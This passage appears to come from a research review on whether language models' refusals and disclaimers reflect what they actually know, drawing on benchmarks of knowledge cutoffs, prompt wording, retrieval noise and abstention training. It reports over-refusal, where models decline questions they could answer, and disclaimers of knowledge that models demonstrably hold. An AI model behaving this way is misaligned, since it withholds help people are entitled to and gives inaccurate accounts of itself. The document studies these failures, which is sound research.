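Claude Sonnet 4's results are some evidence that disclaimers can track knowledge. Between the first and second segments, its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 and its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If each refusal scored 0, its average score on the questions it answered was 1.75 in both segments (1.25/0.713 and 0.93/0.532). The model knew less about the later period, but it also answered fewer questions, and the average quality of its answers stayed the same. The test cannot show how many of the refused questions it could have answered.

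Refusals can also distort the measured dates, because an "I don't know" lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. A model trained to decline everything after its stated cutoff would appear to know nothing after that date. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge this and report refusals separately. At least eleven models from nine companies have a drop in the last two weeks of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops in one model may correspond to stages of training, but the companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage then. A change in the questions or in shared web data is a better explanation.

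Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, found that newer models' knowledge also usually ends before their official cutoff. Jia repeatedly asked each model which way the market had moved in a given month, and dated the end of its knowledge to the last month for which it offered an outcome in more than 10% of attempts. Among the seven models with a usable result and an official cutoff, knowledge ended three to eight months before the cutoff in five, at the cutoff in one and a month after it in one. GPT-5.5's knowledge, for example, ended in June 2025, six months before its cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, the "reliable" cutoff is February 2025, and Jia's measurement is October 2024.

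Jia's measure counts how often a model offers an outcome, and separately checks that the model's answers beat chance overall. Like the news test, this measure can partly reflect how readily the model answers. To separate that from knowledge, a test has to get an answer even when the model responds that it has none.

### An answer and a claim for every fact

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They built their benchmark, FinDendro, for people who test forecasting models on past events, where a model that remembers the outcome can look like a good forecaster. It contains 2,226 US facts dated from 1999 to 2026, including monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Each fact has four prompts, which the model receives separately. For inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, they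 work as follows:

1. The value prompt asks for the figure and offers 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
2. The recall prompt offers each value twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that the model does not know and is guessing.
3. The predict prompt asks the model to predict the figure. It again offers each value twice, with a claim either to know the outcome already or not to know it.
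4. The dated prompt repeats the predict prompt but first tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023, and to answer as it would on that date.

A model could do well on many of these facts without remembering them. For 47% of the numerical facts, choosing the value closest to the previous month's figure gives the right answer, so the researchers leave those out when measuring knowledge. Interest rates stayed the same in 78% of months, so they give a model's accuracy on rises, cuts and no change equal weight. This leaves 1,340 "controlled" facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

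| | Right on controlled facts | Claims to know (all facts) | Right when it claims to know | Right when it disclaims | Gap within the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 0.28 |

The claims come from the recall prompt and the accuracy figures from the value prompt. GPT-5 claims to know 38% of the facts but answers 76% correctly. It answers 61% of the facts it disclaims correctly, so its abstention precision, the share of disclaimed facts it gets wrong, is only 39%. For example, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly "guessed" $55.51. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, overstate their knowledge. Each claims to know about 70% of the facts but answers about 36%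 correctly.

Qian and colleagues also estimate when each model's knowledge ends. They set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's baseline accuracy, measured on facts from 2015 to 2020. A baseline of 83% would give a threshold of 55%. The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, is above the threshold. They use a similar rule to find the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

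| | Last quarter of knowledge | Last quarter of claims | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q3 | Sept 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q4 | None |
| GPT-4o | 2023 Q1 | 2023 Q2 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2021 Q2 | 2023 Q1 | Dec 2023 |

GPT-5 stops claiming to know facts in the same quarter that its knowledge ends. It disclaims all 231 controlled facts from after that quarter and gets 33% of them right, which is close to chance. But its stated cutoff falls in the same quarter, so a model that knew only its official cutoff date could do equally well. Knowing the date doesn't help with facts from before the cutoff. GPT-5 disclaims 46% of those 1,109 facts, and it gets 75% of the disclaimed ones right.

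Llama-3.3-70B is the more useful case because its measured cutoff is far from its stated one. Its accuracy falls to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it continues to claim knowledge for another seven quarters. This delay is fairly stable, staying at six or seven quarters with a lower threshold, one third of the way from chance to the baseline. GPT-4o's delay is much less certain, since the same change increases it from one quarter to six.

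### Is the gap between knowing and claiming real?

GPT-5's 76% accuracy covers the 1,340 controlled facts, but its 38% claim rate covers all 2,226. The researchers' figures for facts before and after the measured cutoff allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5's claim rate is 54% on the 1,109 controlled facts before its cutoff and 0% on the 231 after it, or about 45% across all 1,340. This reduces the gap between accuracy and claim rate from 38 points to 31. By the same calculation, the claim rate on controlled facts is 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 29% for GPT-4o and 52% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rate is still below accuracy for the first two models and above it for Llama.

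Choosing one value from four is also easier than recalling it, and some correct choices will be lucky. But luck explains only a small part of GPT-5's 75% accuracy on the pre-cutoff facts it disclaims. If the model knows a share *s* of these facts and guesses the rest with a 27% chance of being right, then *s* + 0.27(1 − *s*) = 0.75, and *s* is about 66%. GPT-5 scores 33% on facts after its cutoff, slightly above chance, perhaps because it can extend a trend. Using 33% as the guessing rate lowers *s* only to 63%.

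Partial memory is harder to rule out. The four values are about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough idea of the figure may be enough to pick the right one. A model that remembers Intel's share price as "about 55 dollars" can choose $55.51 from a list, but it would probably fail if a user asked for the exact price. "I do not know this value" would then fairly describe what the model could recall without the options. FinDendro's questions are all multiple choice, so its results cannot show how many of the disclaimers are accurate in this sense.

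GPT-5 might also claim knowledge only when it is almost certain. It is right on 95% of the facts it claims to know, and if errors carried a heavy penalty, it would be sensible to disclaim a fact it had a 75% chance of getting right. GPT-5's disclaimers could therefore reflect a real signal of what it knows, applied with a strict threshold. This explanation cannot account for the Qwen models or for Llama-3.3-70B, which claims to know 53% of the economic figures and gets 32% of all the figures right. No sensible threshold would have a model claim knowledge more often than it is right.

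### How much of the claim depends on the date?

Under the simplest date rule, a model would claim to know every fact from before its cutoff and disclaim every fact from after it. None of the four models follows this rule, since each disclaims some facts from before its cutoff. Qian and colleagues test whether the claims predict accuracy beyond what the date predicts by comparing facts from the same period, using five-year blocks before 2021 and half-years afterwards. Within each period, they subtract the model's accuracy on disclaimed facts from its accuracy on claimed ones. The average difference is positive for all four models, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero.

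The difference between these gaps and the overall ones shows roughly how much the date contributes. GPT-5 is 34 points more accurate on facts it claims to know than on facts it disclaims, but only 18 points more accurate within periods. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap falls from 17 points to 8. For these two models, much of the apparent self-knowledge comes from disclaiming recent facts. Within periods, GPT-4o keeps 39 of its 49 points and Llama-3.3-70B keeps 28 of its 29. Llama's claims are a poor guide to when its knowledge of these figures ends, but they help separate the facts it knows from those it doesn't within any one period.

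The remaining gap could still come from the question's topic. GPT-5 claims to know only 5% of the share prices but gets 59% right. DeepSeek-V3.2 claims 2% and gets 49% right, and GPT-4o claims none and gets 33% right. For Federal Reserve decisions, claims and accuracy are much closer. A rule that people remember interest-rate decisions but not exact share prices would produce part of this pattern without any check on the particular fact. The published gaps are calculated within periods but not within topics, so they cannot exclude such a rule.

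There is evidence outside finance that models do rely on general rules of this kind. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognized better, then compared their replies with what each model could actually answer about those names. A model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely other models knew a name. Among the names the model demonstrably knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with its own record of answers. Rankings from three companies' models also agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. The models seem to estimate how famous a name is, which is often a good guide to what a model knows but doesn't reflect the gaps particular to one model.

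A similar estimate might explain Llama's seven quarters. Its score on LLMLagBench's news questions first drops in February 2023, the same quarter in which its FinDendro claims end. Llama may know the main events of 2022 but not that year's monthly figures, and may treat those figures as familiar because the period is. But the news score also falls when a model refuses to answer, so both dates might reflect only where Llama becomes reluctant to answer.

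One result suggests that models' restraint about recent events is linked to their restraint on other questions they are unlikely to be able to answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 750 questions on each of three subjects: events after their cutoffs, invented entities, and obscure but real facts. They scored each model for abstaining or hedging, for avoiding confident errors and for the calibration of its unhedged answers. Across models, scores on the three kinds of question were strongly correlated, at between 0.82 and 0.95. A rule about dates alone would not help a model with a question about an invented scientist. But models are, by design, unlikely to know the answers to any of these questions, so a model that is simply more reluctant to answer anything would tend to do better on all three kinds.

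### Changing the date in the prompt

If a disclaimer depends on a date, changing that date should change the disclaimer even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt that put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They caution that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

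For every fact, FinDendro's dated prompt tells the model to answer as of a date just before the outcome. This cuts GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only falls from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o's claims fall from 33% to 4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 63% to zero, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims instead rise from 37% to 46%.

The fall in claims is weak evidence that GPT-5 misjudges its own knowledge, because the prompt asks it to play a part. Nobody knew June's inflation figure on May 31, 2023, so a model that follows the instruction should disclaim it. The fall does show that the wording of the prompt alone can produce the disclaimer. The accuracy figures are more telling, because they show that GPT-5 still uses remembered values when it labels its answers as predictions. A model that fully played the part would have to forecast, and its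 forecasts should be about as accurate as its answers on facts it never learned. Under the dated prompt, GPT-5 labels 99% of its answers on facts before its measured cutoff as predictions, and 82% of those are right, compared with 39% of its answers on facts after the cutoff.

Models can hold back knowledge from after a stated cutoff to some extent. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told three models to act as if their knowledge ended in a given year, then asked about facts that had since changed. They used only questions that the models answered correctly without the instruction. The models gave the answer appropriate to the earlier date 65% to 81% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 68% to 80% when the researchers asked it to restate its supposed cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date.

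This result and FinDendro's unchanged accuracy come from different tasks. When Asai and colleagues ask whether a later event has occurred, the instruction itself implies the answer "no". FinDendro's four inflation figures are all plausible forecasts, so the date does not favor any of them, and the model has to choose without using what it remembers. A third set of questions, closer to FinDendro's, requires the models to work out consequences that depend on later events but does not name those events. The basic instruction succeeded in only 39% to 62% of these cases. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate on them from 51% to 25%. The researchers suspect that writing out the reasoning leads the model to retrieve the later facts it is supposed to ignore.

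## Is a disclaimer set off by missing knowledge or by the wording of the question?

When a prompt told GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date, the model almost entirely stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but it still picked the right ones about as often as without that instruction. Other experiments also keep the model and the question fixed, but they change something other than the date in the prompt and compare the change in disclaimers with the change in accuracy.

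### An extra answer option

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Half come from FLD, a set of machine-made puzzles about nonsense facts, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. The facts determine the answer in all 1,000 problems. The researchers ran every problem with the options "True" and "False", then again with "Unknown" as a third option.

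| Model and problem set | Right without "Unknown" | Right with it | Chooses "Unknown" | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78% | 53% | 42% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87% | 75% | 19% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 62% | 23% | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84% | 72% | 22% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 77% | 54% | 39% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88% | 79% | 15% | 94% |

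The last column gives correct answers as a share of the problems the model still answered. On average, the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers also added "Unknown" as a fifth option to 2,000 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

Missing knowledge does not easily explain this contrast. On LogiQA, one of the multiple-choice sets, GPT-5.4-nano is right only 51% of the time when "Unknown" is not an option. If it guesses blindly among the four options on every question it cannot solve, it lacks the answer to about two thirds of the questions. But it chooses "Unknown" on less than 6% of LogiQA questions, compared with 69% of FLD problems.

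The wording of the prompts may explain this difference. For the logic problems, the researchers also changed the instruction from deciding whether the conclusion is "true or false" to deciding whether it is "true, false, or undetermined". "Undetermined" is a normal answer in logic, because some sets of facts neither prove nor disprove a conclusion, whereas a multiple-choice exam question normally has one right option. On a logic problem, a model that fails to find a proof can therefore easily mistake its failure for a gap in the facts. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", at least 94.6% of the replies cited an unanswerable problem rather than a difficult one.

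The effect barely depends on the word "Unknown". When Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the rate at which the models chose the third option changed by at most 6.2 points. In one response, a model picked "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention, and that models may have learned to imitate its surface pattern. But the instruction still offered "undetermined" as a verdict, so a model could infer what the third label meant. A better test would add "Cerulean" but limit the instruction to "true or false".

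### How much of the abstention is real uncertainty?

To test whether the models could solve the problems they had declined, Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked again. The models got 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Lucky guesses can be corrected for as they were with GPT-5's disclaimed facts. If the models knew a share *s* of the answers and guessed the rest, then *s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.66, so *s* is about 32%. For a second estimate, a program extracted the conclusion from each model's written reasoning. It found the right conclusion in 41% of the abstentions but the opposite one in 37%, so this estimate is much weaker. The researchers attribute between 32% and 41% of the abstentions to the prompt, which leaves 59% to 68% that may be real uncertainty.

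The prompt could account for a smaller share of the "Unknown" answers. In the follow-up, the models got a second attempt, an instruction to pay more attention, and a hint that they could reason the problem out. They had none of these in the original run without the "Unknown" option. If adding the option left their other answers unchanged, their original answers were correct on about 57% (19.8/34.5) of the problems they later declined. By the same formula, they knew the answer to only 15% of those problems. The formula also treats every problem as either known or a coin toss. A model with a partial proof might have a 60% chance of being right on each problem, and "Unknown" would then be a reasonable response to all of them.

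In one published example, the option cut short reasoning that GPT-5.4-nano could do. Without the option, the model solved an FLD problem by linking five facts into a complete proof that "Kendra is presidential". With it, the model found the last fact in the chain but gave up when no single fact supplied the condition it needed.

The FOLIO example is less convincing. The task is to judge whether Jack is a thing and an iPhone, given that Jack must be human and is either a human or a phone. The conclusion is false, because being human rules out being a phone. When "Uncertain" was an option, the model chose it, reasoning that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and never using the fact that a human can't be a phone. Without the option, it answered "False", which Ling and colleagues count as solving the problem. But a model that had merely failed to find a proof could also answer "False".

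The models' abstentions are informative. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of problems whose facts don't determine an answer, and they chose it more often on FLD problems with longer proofs. On the main problems, abstaining raised their accuracy on the questions they answered from 79% to 91%, whereas random abstention would have left it unchanged.

Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the smaller post-trained models chose "Unknown" more often than their pretrained versions. The gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters, so the effect may be much weaker in the largest assistants. A partner company hosted the three commercial models, and Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public products, so the effect sizes in the table may not apply to those products.

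### Irrelevant documents

Many assistants search for documents before they answer and add the passages they find to the prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when those passages don't help. In one example, a model has learned that the 2022 Winter Olympics ended on February 20. If the search returns only a passage about a bobsledding event on February 14, the model may reply "I don't know".

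They first asked Qwen-2.5-7B each test question repeatedly without documents, to sort the questions into those it knew and those it did not. They then added ten passages that resembled the question but did not contain the answer, or nine such passages and one that did. They compared three versions of the model:

- the original
- a version trained with R-Tuning, on questions without documents
- a version trained on questions with irrelevant passages, where the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it did not

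Each cell below gives the share of known questions that the model refused (the over-refusal rate), then the share of unknown questions that it refused. The second figure is calculated from the published refusal rates and precision.

| | No documents | Ten irrelevant passages | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 7% / 7% |
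| Trained with irrelevant passages | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 17% / 29% |

Irrelevant passages made the R-Tuned model refuse more than two thirds of the questions it could answer without them. The original model's refusals show the problem more clearly, because they were almost unrelated to what it had learned. It refused 36% of the questions it knew the answer to and 37% of those it did not.

Some of these refusals may still have been sensible. The original model's answers were right 41% of the time without documents, but only 17% of the time with ten irrelevant passages. The passages changed the model's ability to answer as well as its willingness, so a refusal may have avoided an error even on a question the model would have gotten right by itself. Models also learn from reading-comprehension tasks, where the right response is to decline if the passage lacks the answer. Over-refusal here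 is measured against what the model can do without documents.

Training with irrelevant passages largely restored the difference between known and unknown questions, with the model refusing 27% of the known ones and 58% of the unknown ones. But when one of the ten passages contained the answer, this version still refused 17% of the known questions and 29% of the unknown ones, while the original model refused none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that refusal-trained models tend to refuse questions they don't know even when a passage supplies the answer.

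### How often a model refuses, and which questions

A change in wording can make a model more or less cautious overall, or it can change which questions the model is cautious about. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about a capital city, 70% about a film's release date and 40% about an athlete's birthday. If it abstains whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, it declines only the birthday question. A prompt that raises this threshold to 80% would make it decline the release date question too. Its knowledge would be the same, and its disclaimers would still fall on the questions it is most likely to get wrong. Another prompt might instead make it decline the capital city question and guess the birthday, so that its disclaimers no longer follow its chance of error.

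Because the wording of a question also affects whether a model gives a disclaimer, a single "I don't know" is weak evidence that the model lacks the answer. The model may still have an internal signal that it lacks an answer, and that signal may still affect what it says. To test this, researchers have to look at which questions the model refuses, as well as how many.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Refusal Index to measure how closely a model's refusals match its lack of knowledge. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

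Measuring both probabilities directly would require many responses to every question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first pass, the model may refuse. In the second, a different prompt makes it answer the questions it refused. Suppose two models each refuse 50 of 100 questions, and each would get 50 wrong if it had to answer them all:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
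| Refuses, and would have been wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Refuses, and would have been right | 10 | 20 |
| Answers wrongly | 10 | 20 |
| Answers correctly | 40 | 30 |

Both models refuse 50% of the questions. Random refusals would include 25 of the 50 questions that each model would get wrong, but A refuses 40 of them and B refuses 30. To turn this overlap between refusals and potential errors into a correlation, the method assumes that every question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, which together follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model refuses if the first score is above one threshold and would err if the second is above another. The refusal and error rates fix the two thresholds, so only *ρ* remains to be estimated.

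When both rates are 50%, the expected share of questions that the model refuses and would have gotten wrong is

1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/(2*π*).

Setting this to 0.40 for A gives *ρ* = 0.81, and setting it to 0.30 for B gives *ρ* = 0.31. The Refusal Index is (6/*π*) arcsin(*ρ*/2), or about 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B.

Real models differ in the same way. On SimpleQA, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model refuses 43% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuses 41%, but their indices are 0.39 and 0.12. Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air refuse 74% and 71%, with indices of 0.49 and 0.15. Of the 16 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 score highest, at 0.52. All the indices are above zero, so refusals generally follow the chance of error to some extent, but none is close to 1. Accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models. The company that trained a model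 predicts its index better than the model's size or accuracy does, which suggests that how a model is trained matters.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether wording changes the index by running five models on four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of a model's refusal rate was on average 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. The index was less stable for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. For most of these models, the wording mainly moved the threshold for refusing and left the ranking of questions nearly intact. All four prompts allowed the models to refuse, so the result does not cover prompts without that permission.

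Unhelpful documents seem to disrupt the ranking itself. Across five models, the average index was 0.48 on questions about facts from Wikipedia. It was 0.32 on a set where half the questions came with passages that lacked the answer, and 0.24 where half came with passages that contradicted each other. The two lower figures are harder to interpret because the benchmark supplies no correct answers for those questions. But a lower index is consistent with the behavior of Qwen-2.5-7B, which refused known and unknown questions about equally often when all the passages were irrelevant.

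### Which training examples teach a model to abstain?

If a prompt's wording can trigger a disclaimer, the fine-tuning examples may have taught the model to associate the two. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 64,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for those that most affect abstention, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Their tool was the influence function, which estimates how a tiny increase in the weight of one training example would change some measure of the trained model. The measure here, *f*, is the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining responses on 300 questions. Most of these questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The influence of an example *z* is

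−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the example and *H* describes the curvature of the overall training loss. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which extra weight on *z* would move the model's parameters. A positive influence means that this movement would make abstention more likely.

One example with high influence is a request for the Social Security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal because she is fictional. One with strongly negative influence is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered with a confident comparison. The method thus predicts that training on refusals of unanswerable requests raises abstention, and that training on confident answers where abstention would be appropriate lowers it.

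Luo and colleagues tested these predictions by retraining the models after either deleting the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of those predicted. The influence scores are therefore poor evidence that these examples produced the models' existing abstention.

Keeping the selected questions but replacing their responses with generic refusals worked much better. OLMo2-7B originally abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting the highest-influence examples raised this to 60%, and rewriting the lowest-influence ones raised it to 63%, while rewriting 1,600 random examples raised it only to 50%. Replacing the selected responses with agreement to help lowered abstention. The rewritten examples made up just 2.5% of the training data, and nobody checked whether the model could answer the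 questions in them. Abstention precision fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%, so some of the new refusals were mistakes.

Shared wording could explain why some examples have so much influence, but Luo and colleagues did not compare the wording of those examples with that of the test questions. Their indirect evidence suggests that the kind of question matters more than any particular refusal phrase. They drew the replacement refusals from 80 templates and varied the style of the 300 target responses. Examples from both ends of the ranking also scored high on an internal measure that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or a false premise. On questions with missing context, rewriting the influential examples often raised abstention no more than rewriting random ones. If the models had simply learned to produce refusal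 phrases more often, abstention should have risen more evenly across question types.

However, unanswerable questions often have recognizable wording. One of the 300 asks how long it will be before AI takes over the world, and many unanswerable questions about the future have a similar form. The internal measure could partly reflect this wording. Separating wording from answerability would require training data with pairs of nearly identical questions, only one of which has an answer. Even that would not test questions that have answers the model doesn't know.

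## Does abstention learned on one kind of question carry over to others?

Luo and colleagues' rewritten refusals often did little to improve abstention on questions with missing context. A model can therefore learn to abstain on one kind of question and still answer another kind that it shouldn't.

To help separate the two hypotheses, researchers train a model to abstain on one set of questions and then test it on another. If the model abstains because its recall is weak, it should be able to do so on topics and in formats that its abstention training never covered, but if it has learned which questions usually go with "I don't know", it should become less selective as questions look less like its training examples. Researchers have to count wrongful abstentions as well as correct ones, because a model that has only become more reluctant to answer also abstains more on the new set.

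### New topics in a familiar format

The best-known claim that abstention carries over comes from Zhang and colleagues, who introduced R-Tuning. In 2023 they called refusal a "meta-skill", an ability that doesn't depend on any one task. They fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a mixture of five datasets, which included factual questions, exam questions and questions about documents. They then tested the models on HaluEval-QA, which wasn't in the mixture.

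They scored each model by average precision. They ranked its answers from most to least confident, calculated the share of correct answers up to and including each correct one, and averaged those shares. A high score means the correct answers are near the top of the ranking.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 75.7 | 80.4 |

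The gains are small for the two smaller models, and average precision also rises when a model simply gets more questions right. HaluEval-QA isn't very different from the training data. One of its sample questions is about which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and one from HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets, is about which of two magazines started first. Both questions come with supporting text.

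A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues split two datasets in half by topic: ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They trained on one half of each and tested on both halves. They used the variant of R-Tuning that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, so every response is either an answer or a refusal.

After the training, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 30% of the questions on new ParaRel topics and refused the rest. Before the training, it had been right on 69% of the questions it later answered and on 34% of the whole set, so the published figures imply that it had been right on only about 20% of those it later refused. The table applies the same calculation to all four tests, counting a question as known if the original model got it right.

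| Test questions | Refuses known | Refuses unknown | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | 17% | 84% | 0.84 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 40% | 86% | 0.73 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43% | 68% | 0.62 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 37% | 65% | 0.64 |

Abstention did transfer to the new topics, because the model refused unknown questions far more often than known ones despite having seen no refusals on those topics. On ParaRel, moving to new topics more than doubled over-refusal but did not reduce the share of unknown questions that the model refused. On MMLU, the move made almost no difference, though the model separated known from unknown questions less well there even on familiar topics. Lucky guesses explain part of that weakness, because the exam has four options per question and the original model got some of the "known" questions right by chance.

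The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. It answered only 2% to 6% of the MMLU questions and got about a quarter of those right, as it would have by guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contains questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats. The second contains questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo, and the third is the unanswerable part of SelfAware. The R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%. But the test included no answerable questions, because the researchers left out the 2,337 in SelfAware, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 13-billion-parameter replacement variant refused at least 99% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused 70% of the ordinary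 questions on new ParaRel topics. A general tendency to refuse could therefore account for much of the refusal on the unanswerable sets.

### From questions about dates to other tests

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who tested irrelevant documents.) They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, each paired with a long document. Some of the questions have no answer for the period they ask about. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o replied "Pierre Fabre", but the right response is "No Answer" because, according to the dataset, their marriage ran from 1968 to 1974.

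After training, the researchers tested the models on three sets that have nothing to do with dates:

- 3,000 questions from SQuAD, each with a passage. For 1,531 of them, the passage doesn't contain the answer.
- MMLU, modified so that 12% of the questions have no correct option. The researchers deleted the right answer from those questions and a wrong one from the rest, leaving three options each time.
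- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, with the same modification.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model before and after supervised fine-tuning on the easier half of TimeQA. The totals for answerable questions on MMLU and HellaSwag follow from the 12% share.

| Test set | Correct abstentions | Wrongful abstentions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 193 → 1,062 of 1,531 | 19 → 330 of 1,469 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
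| MMLU | 17 → 42 of 240 | 60 → 92 of 1,760 | 0.52 → 0.56 |
| HellaSwag | 7 → 33 of 240 | 44 → 134 of 1,760 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

On SQuAD, the model abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13%. It also wrongly abstained on more of the answerable questions (22%, up from 1%), but it became much better at telling the two kinds apart. On the multiple-choice sets, it still failed to abstain on more than four fifths of the questions with no correct option, and its abstentions were only slightly better than random.

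Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The researchers applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter model after a short round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning. On SQuAD, the model's correct abstentions fell from 1,266 to 11, and its wrongful abstentions fell from 1,047 of the 1,469 answerable questions to 4. The original model had abstained often whether or not a question was answerable, and its AUROC was 0.56. Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention without teaching the model to recognize which questions were unanswerable. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model did better. Correct abstentions fell to 1,052, but wrongful ones fell further, to 665, and AUROC rose to 0.62.

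The model trained by reinforcement learning could abstain on TimeQA itself. In the main run on the easier half, it abstained on 38% of the unanswerable test questions and 9% of the answerable ones. On SQuAD, it abstained on less than 1% of each kind. For example, it answered "Netherlands" when asked which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy, although the passage mentions that the Netherlands often uses it.

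### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies reached different conclusions, but their results are similar. R-Tuning had an AUROC of 0.73 on new ParaRel topics, where the questions had the same format as in training. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model also had an AUROC of 0.73 on SQuAD, which, like TimeQA, supplies a passage and expects a short answer or "No Answer". The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and tests differ, but both results suggest that supervised training to abstain carries over fairly well to new subjects when the task stays the same, and the weak results come from tests that changed the task.

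The training labels also marked different kinds of gap. R-Tuning's labels come from the model's own errors, so weak recall is a useful cue, and it can occur on any topic. TimeQA labels a question "No Answer" when the document names nobody for those dates, regardless of what the model can recall. The useful cue there is a mismatch between the question and the text, which also helps on SQuAD. It doesn't help on an MMLU question with no correct option, because recognizing that all three options are wrong requires enough knowledge of the subject, such as chemistry or law.

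Training on unanswerable questions can produce a reading skill that transfers to other reading tests without making the model any better at noticing what it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues show that this kind of abstention carries over to only a limited range of questions. None of their training examples taught the model to abstain based on what it could recall, so their results don't show whether that kind of abstention has the same limit.

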